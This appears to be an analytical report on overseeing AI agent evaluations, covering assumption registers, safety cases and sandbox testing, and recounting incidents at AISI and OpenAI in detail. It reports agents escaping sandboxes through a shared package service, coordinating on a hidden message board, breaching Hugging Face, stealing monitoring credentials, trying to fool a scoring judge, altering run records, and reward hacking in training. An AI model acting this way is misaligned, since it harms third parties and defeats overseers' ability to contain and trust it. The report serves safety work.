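Mylius applied the method to a hypothetical AI company whose research agent might leak its code. Several of the causes he found were false beliefs, such as the belief that resetting the agent's memory had erased everything. He compared the results with an existing safety argument for the same scenario and found factors that were not explicit in it. That argument was only a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive, so it was easy to improve on. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

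The method may require only a small team. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but this is a company's estimate about its own past, and it concerns the reliability of ordinary software.

### The assumption register

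The overseer can collect these beliefs in a register, with one row for each assumption and five columns.

The first column states the belief specifically enough to test, such as "The agent can reach these two addresses and no others" rather than "The sandbox is secure." The second gives the evidence for the belief, and it matters whether somebody ran a test or only heard it from a supplier. The third names an event that would show the belief to be wrong. The overseer has to choose this event before the run, when there is no result to defend.

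The fourth column lists who would notice that event. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) proposes that evaluators keep network records and transcripts good enough to identify a violation promptly. A log that someone will read next week doesn't meet this standard. If nobody would notice the event, recording that is still useful to the overseer. The last column gives the belief's expiry, which can be a date but often makes more sense as an event, such as a new model, a new tool or a change to the prompt.

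A register for an agent should cover at least these areas:

- Network: which outside systems the agent can reach, and whether it can send data as well as fetch it.
- Credentials: which passwords and access tokens it can find, and everything they allow (at PocketOS, this included deleting the database).
- Shared services: which systems the sandbox has in common with other work, such as a server that supplies software packages.
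- Other agents: whether agents can communicate, and through which channels.
- Persistence between runs: what one run can leave behind for the next, including on websites that the overseer doesn't control.
- Time and budget: how long the agent can work, how much it can spend, and what stops it.
- Instructions: what the prompt permits and forbids, and whether its factual statements are true.
- Scoring: what the scorer actually checks, and which other routes would satisfy it.

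Most of this list overlaps with official advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary US guide from NIST, NSA and CISA, tells organisations to limit agents' access to what the task needs, restrict communication between agents, use infrastructure only once where possible, and state the limits of the task in the instructions. It also tells them to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The overseer has to add scoring separately, because the guide is about incidents and a scorer that passes bad work may never cause one.

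A register for AISI's evaluation might have looked like this. The first three beliefs and the grounds for them come from AISI's account. Judging by what went wrong, the set-up depended on the last two. The other entries are a reconstruction.

| Belief | Evidence for it | What would show it false | Who would notice | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents will use the internet to fetch tools | The risk seemed acceptable with earlier models | An agent opens an account or messages someone | Security staff, after the fact | With each new model |
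| Agents need no explicit limits on their conduct online | The models have had alignment training | An agent targets anyone outside the exercise | Nobody during the run | With each new model |
| General security monitoring is enough | None given | A staged violation goes unnoticed | Whoever staged it | When agents gain new access |
| The agent can see a way to solve the task within its scope | The task's design | A tester using only the prompt gets stuck | The task's author | When the prompt changes |
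| Each run starts afresh | None given | An agent finds something an earlier one left | Nobody during the run | After every run |

The evidence column is the weakest part of the table. The first two beliefs rest on general experience with other models, and nobody had tested either one on Mythos 5. AISI concedes that it didn't revisit its judgement of the risk quickly enough. It also says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so anyone filling in the first row would have had to explain why this evaluation was an exception.

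The first two beliefs are about the agent's propensities, not its environment, but they belong in the register because the overseer was relying on them to keep an open connection safe.

The fourth belief was false in some runs. A misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. The prompt can't fully explain why the agent went out of bounds, since in some other runs it had the instructions it needed and did so anyway.

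The fifth failed in a way few people would have predicted, when one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and telling them how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what the first agent had left behind. The nine Mythos 5 runs were therefore not independent decisions to misbehave, and the rate of one in five is a poor guide to what the model would do elsewhere. CyberScoop reports a similar case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens left by another agent.

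A register can also show that several beliefs depend on the same thing. After its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several, including explicit boundaries. In a register, that reliance would appear as many rows with the same entry under "evidence".

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and was resuming most of its work. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will assess outside evaluators' requests for internet access and their conditions for stopping a run, which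 gives a second organisation the chance to object to the first row before anything happens.

Outside readers can help here. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that AISI had run these agents without network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were also off. He had the benefit of hindsight, but a sceptical colleague who spent ten minutes with the table might well have made the same point in advance.

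### Safety cases and written predictions

A more ambitious way to record assumptions is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Mylius shows how to build one from an STPA. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy. Claims that each loss will not occur support it, claims that the system prevents each hazard support those, and so on down to the causes and the evidence that somebody has dealt with them.

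Unlike a register, the argument shows which claims depend on which assumptions. If an incident disproves an assumption, the developer can trace the claims that relied on it. In a register, a false belief about the network is a single row, and the overseer has to work out which results it undermines. An extra column listing the results that depend on each assumption would help.

On the other hand, someone writing a safety case has a conclusion to defend, and may simply state an assumption and move on. A register has a column for how each belief could turn out to be false. It is also much shorter, which matters because people may not write a full safety case. Mylius cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give a high level of assurance. When Mylius looked at the companies' published safety frameworks, he found workshops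 and expert discussions but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

The overseer can also write down what they expect the agent to do, in a form that a program can check. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user adds a clinic appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

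Their procedure adapts STPA. They list the people affected, what each of them values, and the loss that would result if the agent failed to respect it. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so a late message is also a loss. From these losses they derive requirements, which they then turn into rules precise enough for a machine to apply. One rule is that an email must not contain anything private to someone other than its recipient. Another is that after changing an event, the agent must immediately email each attendee exactly once. A program separate from the agent would inspect every tool call before it takes effect and block it, require it, allow it or refer it to the user.

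Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model, using a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the tool quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but with them it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right, so that assumption belongs in the register too. If someone marks the clinic appointment as public, the email passes every check.

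They chose a narrow agent because it is hard to state precise requirements for one that does everything. A hacking evaluation is also hard to specify in advance, because it tests what methods the agent will think of. But the overseer can still predict where the agent will use those methods. AISI could have written, "The agent will download files from these sites and will send nothing to any other." A program can check that and stop the run at the first violation.

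### Inferring beliefs the overseer hasn't stated

People often can't list their own assumptions. Some researchers try to work around this by asking well-chosen questions, and others by watching what people do.

Mechergui and Sreedharan, who devised the two-switch example, also developed an algorithm for inferring what a person wanted. It uses the reward function and the person's model of the environment to work out which plans the person would have considered best. The person can't have meant to forbid a state that any of those plans passes through, and all of those plans must pass through any state the person wanted the agent to visit.

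This produces two lists. One has the states that none of the plans reach, any of which the person might want the agent to avoid. The other has the states that all of the plans reach, any of which might be a goal. Both lists are too long, since people are indifferent to most states. The algorithm then looks for a plan that, in the actual environment, avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If it can't find one, it finds the plan with the smallest total violation and asks the person whether the agent needs to avoid or visit the states where the violations occur. It corrects the lists and tries again.

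In one of their test problems, for instance, a movable walkway gives the agent an easy route that the person doesn't know about. Because the person has never considered the squares along that route, the reward function is not a reliable guide to them. The algorithm treats them as possibly forbidden and asks before using them if it has no other way to satisfy both lists.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the new algorithm on five kinds of grid world, which are small maps of up to 144 squares. On average it needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions, depending on the problem, and less than four minutes even on the largest grids. An earlier question-based method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design took less than a second but asked no questions, and its plans broke between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average. The new algorithm's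 plans broke none, as its design guarantees.

The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and the algorithm has an accurate copy of the person's model. In the tests, a program gave the right answer every time, and the researchers supplied the model. The method therefore needs as input a model that overseers find hard to write down. A register, if one existed, could supply part of it. An agent in AISI's evaluation might then have asked whether it should avoid contacting strangers, since nothing the evaluators had planned involved doing so. This is only an analogy, because no one could list every state of the internet as one can list the squares of a grid.

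Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning the person's model from behaviour, and point to an earlier method for doing so in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). That method is based on the idea that a seemingly foolish action may be sensible given what the person believes it will do. For example, someone who brakes too late on ice probably wants to stop but expects the road to grip.

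Their model assumes that a person in state s chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where

Q(s,a) = the average, over the next states s′ that the person expects, of R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)

R is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is the discount factor. Earlier methods used the real environment to calculate which states come next, and adjusted R until it explained the person's actions. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks where R is already known, and adjust the next states the person is assumed to expect until they explain the person's actions.

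One task isn't enough to infer what a person believes from their actions. If they are always trying to reach the same target, anything they do fits a belief that every button leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that people's beliefs stay fairly close to reality. In simulations, using more tasks gave more accurate results. A standard method could also work out what a mistaken user wanted when it used the recovered beliefs, but not when it assumed that the user understood the environment.

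They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant program used this to work out where each player was trying to go, and fired the thrusters that would take the craft there. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

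This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know how something works and still plan with a simpler model of it because the full one is too demanding. The study was also small, and the method described players' beliefs with at most seven numbers, far fewer than an overseer's beliefs about a computer network would need.

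Another difficulty with using this method on overseers is that it requires knowing what they are trying to achieve. AISI's decision to open the internet is equally consistent with believing that agents would only fetch tools and with believing that they might do worse but accepting the risk for a more realistic test. AISI's account contains something of both, and nobody could have separated them by looking at the configuration, so it would have been quicker to ask AISI.

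### Assumptions nobody thinks to write

Anthropic's false belief about internet access was already written in the prompt, so a register would have helped only by requiring evidence for it. The belief that runs start afresh is harder to catch. AISI says it did not anticipate the extent and severity of what its agents did, and people don't write down an assumption that something won't happen if they have never imagined it.

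STPA makes the search more systematic, but its four questions apply only to commands that appear in the diagram. If the analyst leaves out GitHub as a channel for messages between agents, the questions will not cover it. Mylius expects that language models could do part of the analysis, which would make a wider search practical, but their analysis would also rest on assumptions. When *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis, the hazards included unlogged model calls and a report released with unresolved errors.

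Near-misses are a better way to find rows missing from the register. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and they advise organisations to set criteria in advance for recognising such events. For example, an agent's attempt to reach a blocked address does no harm, but it shows the overseer a route that may not be in the register.

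The overseer can also limit the damage from a missing row. The agencies recommend a strict allowlist, which blocks every connection except approved ones, with a monitored gateway for the traffic it allows. With an allowlist, the agent can't reach GitHub if nobody thought about it. With an open connection, the same omission let agents approach real people for up to three days. The allowlist protects against forgotten destinations only if all traffic goes through the gateway, so that assumption needs a row too.

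## Testing whether the agent is really isolated

On 9 July 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations tried to connect directly to the internet, and the company's network controls blocked it. The agent then got online through a service it had permission to use. Anyone who had tested only the direct connection could easily have concluded that the agent was isolated.

The service supplied software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other programs rely on. In the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI explains that it wanted agents to be able to install the packages they needed with less direct contact with the outside. Instead of letting its sandboxes contact the public package libraries, it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial product that fetched packages from outside and stored them for the agents. This reduced direct contact, but it also put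 a machine with internet access within the agents' reach.

### No connection and no path

Even if an agent's sandbox can't send requests directly to the internet, the agent may still reach it through one or more other systems. In OpenAI's set-up, the sandbox could send requests to the package service, which could send requests to the internet. OpenAI now calls this "transitive" access and bans it for high-risk work.

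A chain of arrows doesn't mean that the agent can send anything it wants. The package service was supposed only to fetch packages, so OpenAI's belief that the agents were isolated depended on a second belief, that the service would do nothing else. This second belief was much harder to check than a firewall rule, and it was false because the software had flaws that nobody had yet reported.

Two agents can also communicate through any system that one can change and the other can read. OpenAI gave each run its own sandbox, but many runs used the same package service, at first with the same login. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that the service isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could therefore see traces of each other's downloads before any of them had tried to make contact,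 and they could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

To reach the internet, the agents needed an unknown flaw, which OpenAI could have searched for without success. But they could talk to each other without exploiting any flaw, and a tester would have discovered that channel at any time by leaving a file in the service from one sandbox and looking for it from another.

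### What OpenAI believed and what happened

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. In the round that began on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Most of those that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Like AISI, OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking.

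Agents got out of OpenAI's environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using passwords they found online and previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrator access to several clusters of machines within 13 hours of first controlling part of one server. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' main aim was to find out how the ExploitGym scorer worked so that they could fool it.

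| What OpenAI took to be true | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents in these runs could not reach the internet | An agent reached a public website early on 8 July |
| Each agent worked alone | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
| The package service only supplied packages | Agents used it as a message board and a way out |
| Activity would stay inside the test | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
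| Rebuilding the service on 6 July had closed the way out | Agents found another in less than 48 hours |

The counts come from Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts. They traced a random sample of messages back to their writers and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This was far too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They caught it making errors, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The scale of the activity is well established, but details such as the share of agents that took a particular action are less certain.

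When OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged the attack on 21 July, it still wrote that its benchmarks ran in a "highly isolated environment". Security Affairs' *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* calls the same infrastructure weakly isolated. The infrastructure can fairly be called highly isolated if one looks at its direct connections, but weakly isolated if one looks at its shared services.

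### The signals from May to July

The first signs appeared during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get them through the package service. It failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it was missing, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet.

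At about that time, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't report what the team made of this or whom it told, but acknowledges that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This suggests that people who think they are seeing a quirk of training will try to correct the model and may not think to report a security breach.

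On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other machines. They understood most of what was happening two weeks before agents first ran code at Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

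OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so staff who believed the sandbox was still containing the agents could have taken the alert as a sign that an agent was working hard. Everything they had seen was also inside OpenAI's own network, so they may have thought nobody else was at risk. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before.

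OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' passwords, and brought up a clean copy with the known flaw blocked. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the product's developer. This was a quick and competent response to a compromised server, which is presumably what they thought they had. Other responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication.

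OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, after fixing a flaw in one program. The decision makes sense if that flaw was the whole problem, but much less sense if agents would look for any way to use a shared service. The clean copy contained none of the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the board and the way out both existed, and the model's agents soon rebuilt both. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed on 6 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, another attempt succeeded. That night an agent started what became the main message board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it.

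Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events. The company didn't know which model was responsible. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Neither guess included the possibility that the agents were part of a developer's own test.

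OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether the intruder had affected its data, and evidently saw itself as a possible victim. Hugging Face had the record of the attack, and OpenAI had weeks of evidence that its agents were breaking out of their environment, but neither company knew what the other had.

A second security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. They found passwords for Hugging Face among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords because the intruder had taken them, and it had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion by making this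 request to Hugging Face.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That is a fair description of 8 to 19 July, but people did receive the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, investigated them and found real evidence. More such alerts might not have helped while the people receiving them still believed the agents were contained.

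### Tracing and testing the boundary

An overseer can start by drawing a map with systems as points and arrows showing which systems can contact which. For each system the agent can contact, they list what that system can contact, who else uses it, and what it stores after a run ends, then repeat this for every further system they find. OpenAI says such paths can run through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. The map should include passwords, because each one can open more connections. It should also include the controls themselves, because an agent that can change the network can create new paths. On 19 July, agents gained enough control of OpenAI's cloud account to open part of its internal network to traffic from the internet. OpenAI is now adding controls to stop any workload from changing its own boundaries.

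Removing a connection is often easier than proving it safe. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment. If agents need packages, an overseer could load a separate set into each sandbox before the run and delete it afterwards, so that the agents share nothing.

The next step is to test the boundary itself, because the configuration file records only what somebody asked for. Trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox would have exposed Anthropic's false belief in a few seconds. To test for indirect paths, the overseer can set up a server that no agent should be able to contact, try to reach it through every service on the drawing, and check the server to see whether anything arrived. Ideally, somebody other than the author of the configuration should design these tests, because an author who forgot the package service when writing the configuration will also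 leave it out of the tests.

An AI agent can help testers find leaks they overlooked. For AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about why it was there. They had blocked all connections out of the sandbox except those to internal language model gateways. OpenClaw identified AISI, worked out the full name of the employee running the agent, and mapped part of the institute's cloud systems. It also obtained a list of over a thousand AISI models, whose names revealed what the institute had been researching and when. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information.

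The researchers had asked the agent to explore, so its discoveries don't show what an agent would do when working on something else. But the exploration was a productive test of the environment, because each discovery was something about the sandbox that the researchers had presumably thought was hidden from the agent.

Overseers can also use standard tests such as SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI introduced in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of a container, a common type of sandbox. This checks only one way out of a sandbox. In OpenAI's July runs, agents were already online through the package service the day before any of them gained control of the machine hosting its sandbox. Even a container that no agent could break out of would have left that path to the internet open.

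All of these tests can find a way out, but they can't prove that none exists. Suppose 300 attempts to get out all fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the overseer can't confidently rule out a 1% rate. Over 10,000 runs, that rate would mean about 100 escapes. When agents can communicate, a single escape may be enough to give the others access too. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July and posted them on the message board, where all the others could use them.

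The test should also last as long as the real run and use an equally strong model. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the message board, so an hour of testing is poor evidence about a run that lasts for days. A realistic test is itself risky, because it puts a strong agent in a sandbox that nobody has fully tested. The overseer could start with a weaker model or a short time limit, and move to stronger models and longer runs only after checking the results.

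OpenAI now argues that testing an environment once isn't enough, because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. Repairing a service counts as a change, as the events of 8 July showed, and so does putting a new model in an old sandbox. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly, and eventually continuously. This is a sensible use of the models, although models from the same family may overlook the same things.

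Training environments need the same checks. In October, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself, and that several oversight practices haven't kept up. OpenAI's message board is an example, since agents started it during training, weeks before the attack.

### Alerts and the power to stop

Some alerts need much less interpretation than others. A network scan might be part of a hacking exercise, so somebody has to decide what it means. But if a run is supposed to have no internet access, a connection to a public website can't be part of the exercise, and it shows that the belief about isolation is false, whatever the agent was trying to do. The alert can go straight to the people who hold that belief.

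The monitoring has to run somewhere the agents can't reach. On 19 July, agents obtained passwords belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, among hundreds of other secrets. OpenAI's plan now calls for several independent controls, so that an agent that defeats one still has to get past the others. The drawing also has to be checked for whether the controls are independent, because an agent with access to an account that can change two of them could defeat both.

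OpenAI is also extending its chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to cover every workload where a model has tools. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were often very open about their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI built that system knowing what had happened, and an alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

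A new rule about doubtful cases may therefore matter more. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff would then need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it.

Somebody also needs the authority and the means to stop a run. OpenAI is clarifying who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. It is building tools to halt evaluations by task or type of agent, and working on a way to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. According to Security Affairs, OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is developing "automated shutdown capabilities".

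OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, whereas AISI had stopped all of its runs within an hour. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Overseers should have whoever is assigned to stop a run practise doing it, and should check after a shutdown that nothing is still running.

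The attack on Hugging Face had slowed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them, but couldn't identify it.

### What tight isolation costs

Agents are hard to isolate because they need outside resources. An agent without software packages may fail because it lacks a tool, and the evaluator will then underestimate its abilities. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. OpenAI accepted slower research when it tightened its controls after the incident.

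AISI warns that an agent can also recognise an evaluation from the absence of ordinary details in its sandbox, and may then behave differently or deliberately do badly. If so, an overseer who removes every path and every clue could end up with a test that is safe but doesn't show how the agent normally behaves. AISI doesn't say how large this effect is, and didn't measure it in its OpenClaw experiment.

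These drawbacks are real, but poor isolation also makes results less realistic. OpenAI wanted to know what one agent could do with one flaw, but it got runs in which hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries and looked for ways to fool the scorer. Their scores would have been hard to interpret even if the agents had never interacted with Hugging Face.

A stored copy of the web is one possible compromise, since agents can read realistic pages without contacting anyone. OpenAI will let high-risk workloads use only this kind of cached service, and only when a task needs it. The overseer should test this service as carefully as the package service, because agents used a web cache that OpenAI ran in May to publish material on Hugging Face.

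The alternative is to rely more on the agent's own restraint. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public products. These preliminary results suggest that better instructions could make agents much safer without taking away any tools. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Instructions alone probably won't prevent them either, because with tens of thousands of agents, a rate a hundred times lower could still leave a few that look for a way out, and any one of them could tell the rest if they share a service.

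## Checking that tasks can be solved and that scores measure the intended skill

Many of the agents that escaped OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation were working on tasks that probably had no legitimate solution. Nobody intended this, but some of the flaws that agents are supposed to exploit in ExploitGym can't be used in an attack. An agent that keeps working on such a task has little left to try except finding another way to pass.

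Anyone who relies on a score assumes that the task has a legitimate solution and that an agent needs the intended skill to pass. A skilled agent's score will be too low if the task has no legitimate solution, and an agent's score can be too high if it can pass without the skill. An impossible task can also raise an agent's score if the agent gets credit for bypassing it, and a scorer may fail correct work, as in the Terminal-Bench example of the unnamed file path.

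*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns these assumptions into two conditions on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scorer). A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the intended skill. It has outcome validity if the scorer passes an agent exactly when the agent has solved the task.

### ExploitGym's unsolved tasks

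Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym* from real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. They didn't have a working attack for every task, since writing one is hard even for experts. Together, the models they tested solved 239 tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the rest may have no solution.

OpenAI later found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) over many attempts. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

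A task that nobody has solved may still be possible. Difficulty could partly explain the 93%, because agents with hard tasks worked longer and had more time to find the board. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. The most likely explanation is that some agents obtained the correct flag without using the specified flaw.

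### A check that did not exist

In ExploitGym's original design, the flag is stored where an agent should be able to reach it only through a successful attack. Wang and colleagues found that agents often exploited a different flaw from the one specified in the task. They therefore count a success only if a separate AI judge reads the run and confirms that the agent used the specified flaw.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the specified flaw |
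|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |

Without the judge, GPT-5.5 would have scored 23% instead of 13%.

The overseer also has to trust the judge, so Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 runs. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly passed two runs. Only the Opus judge scored the two Claude models in the table, so their success counts may be slightly high.

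OpenAI's configuration of ExploitGym ran no judge, but the agents didn't know this. Their instructions said that other approaches would fail, and they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge. Within hours of starting the message board, they could work out correct flags without attacking their targets. The agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting those flags, according to Wijk and colleagues. But they believed the judge would disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it, which led them to Hugging Face. Some also tried to alter the records of their own runs.

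OpenAI's set-up also wrongly treated a correct flag as proof that the agent had exploited the target. If the agents had understood the scorer, they might have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have received a near-perfect score that was almost no evidence of the agents' skill. Somebody might then have noticed the problem, because the agents would suddenly have passed 198 tasks that no model had solved.

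Running the judge would have made the scores more accurate, but agents with impossible tasks still couldn't have succeeded honestly, so they would still have had a reason to fool the judge.

### How broken training tasks reward workarounds

OpenAI also found accidentally impossible tasks in training. The agent that tried to get through the package service on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet and needed files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. The agent that left a note on 12 May needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach either.

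In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's update time read noon on 22 April 2025. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored the machine, got past its access controls and changed the time, and the scorer rewarded it.

Suppose an agent attempts an impossible task 100 times. In 98 runs it honestly reports the problem and scores 0, and in the other two it uses a workaround and scores 1. Training strengthens behavior that scores higher than the other attempts, so on this task it can strengthen only the workaround. On a solvable task, honest successes would also score 1. If all 100 runs had scored 0, the agent would have had no difference in scores to learn from, so a broken task may do no harm until an agent finds a workaround.

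OpenAI's records fit this account. Its agents probed outside the permitted bounds more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. The trend doesn't show how much of the increase came from impossible tasks, because solvable tasks can also reward the wrong conduct. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. It found a way to access the hidden copy and submitted that copy as its own work, and training reinforced this too.

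### Broken tasks in published benchmarks

Researchers have found the same faults in many public benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 benchmarks, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting results.

In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The scorer passes the agent on these tasks if the booking records haven't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. It therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%.

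OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, scored a leading agent 28 percentage points too low on its Chrome browser tasks. Its scorer looked for particular elements on live web pages, and those pages had changed since the developers wrote it. This broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks.

The SWE-bench family of benchmarks uses bugs that programmers once fixed in public software projects. The agent receives the code from before the fix, and the scorer runs tests on the agent's version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a version that experts had already screened. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% were flawed. In one, the tests required a function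 with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, and the problems OpenAI didn't audit may include more.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and that human engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

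The best models had scored 80.3% on this benchmark. The engineers judged only 66% of its tasks to be sound, which would mean that at least 14 points of that score came from broken tasks. They named tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. If they were right, models also passed tasks with other faults, such as tests that check for something the task description leaves out.

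### Answers within the agent's reach

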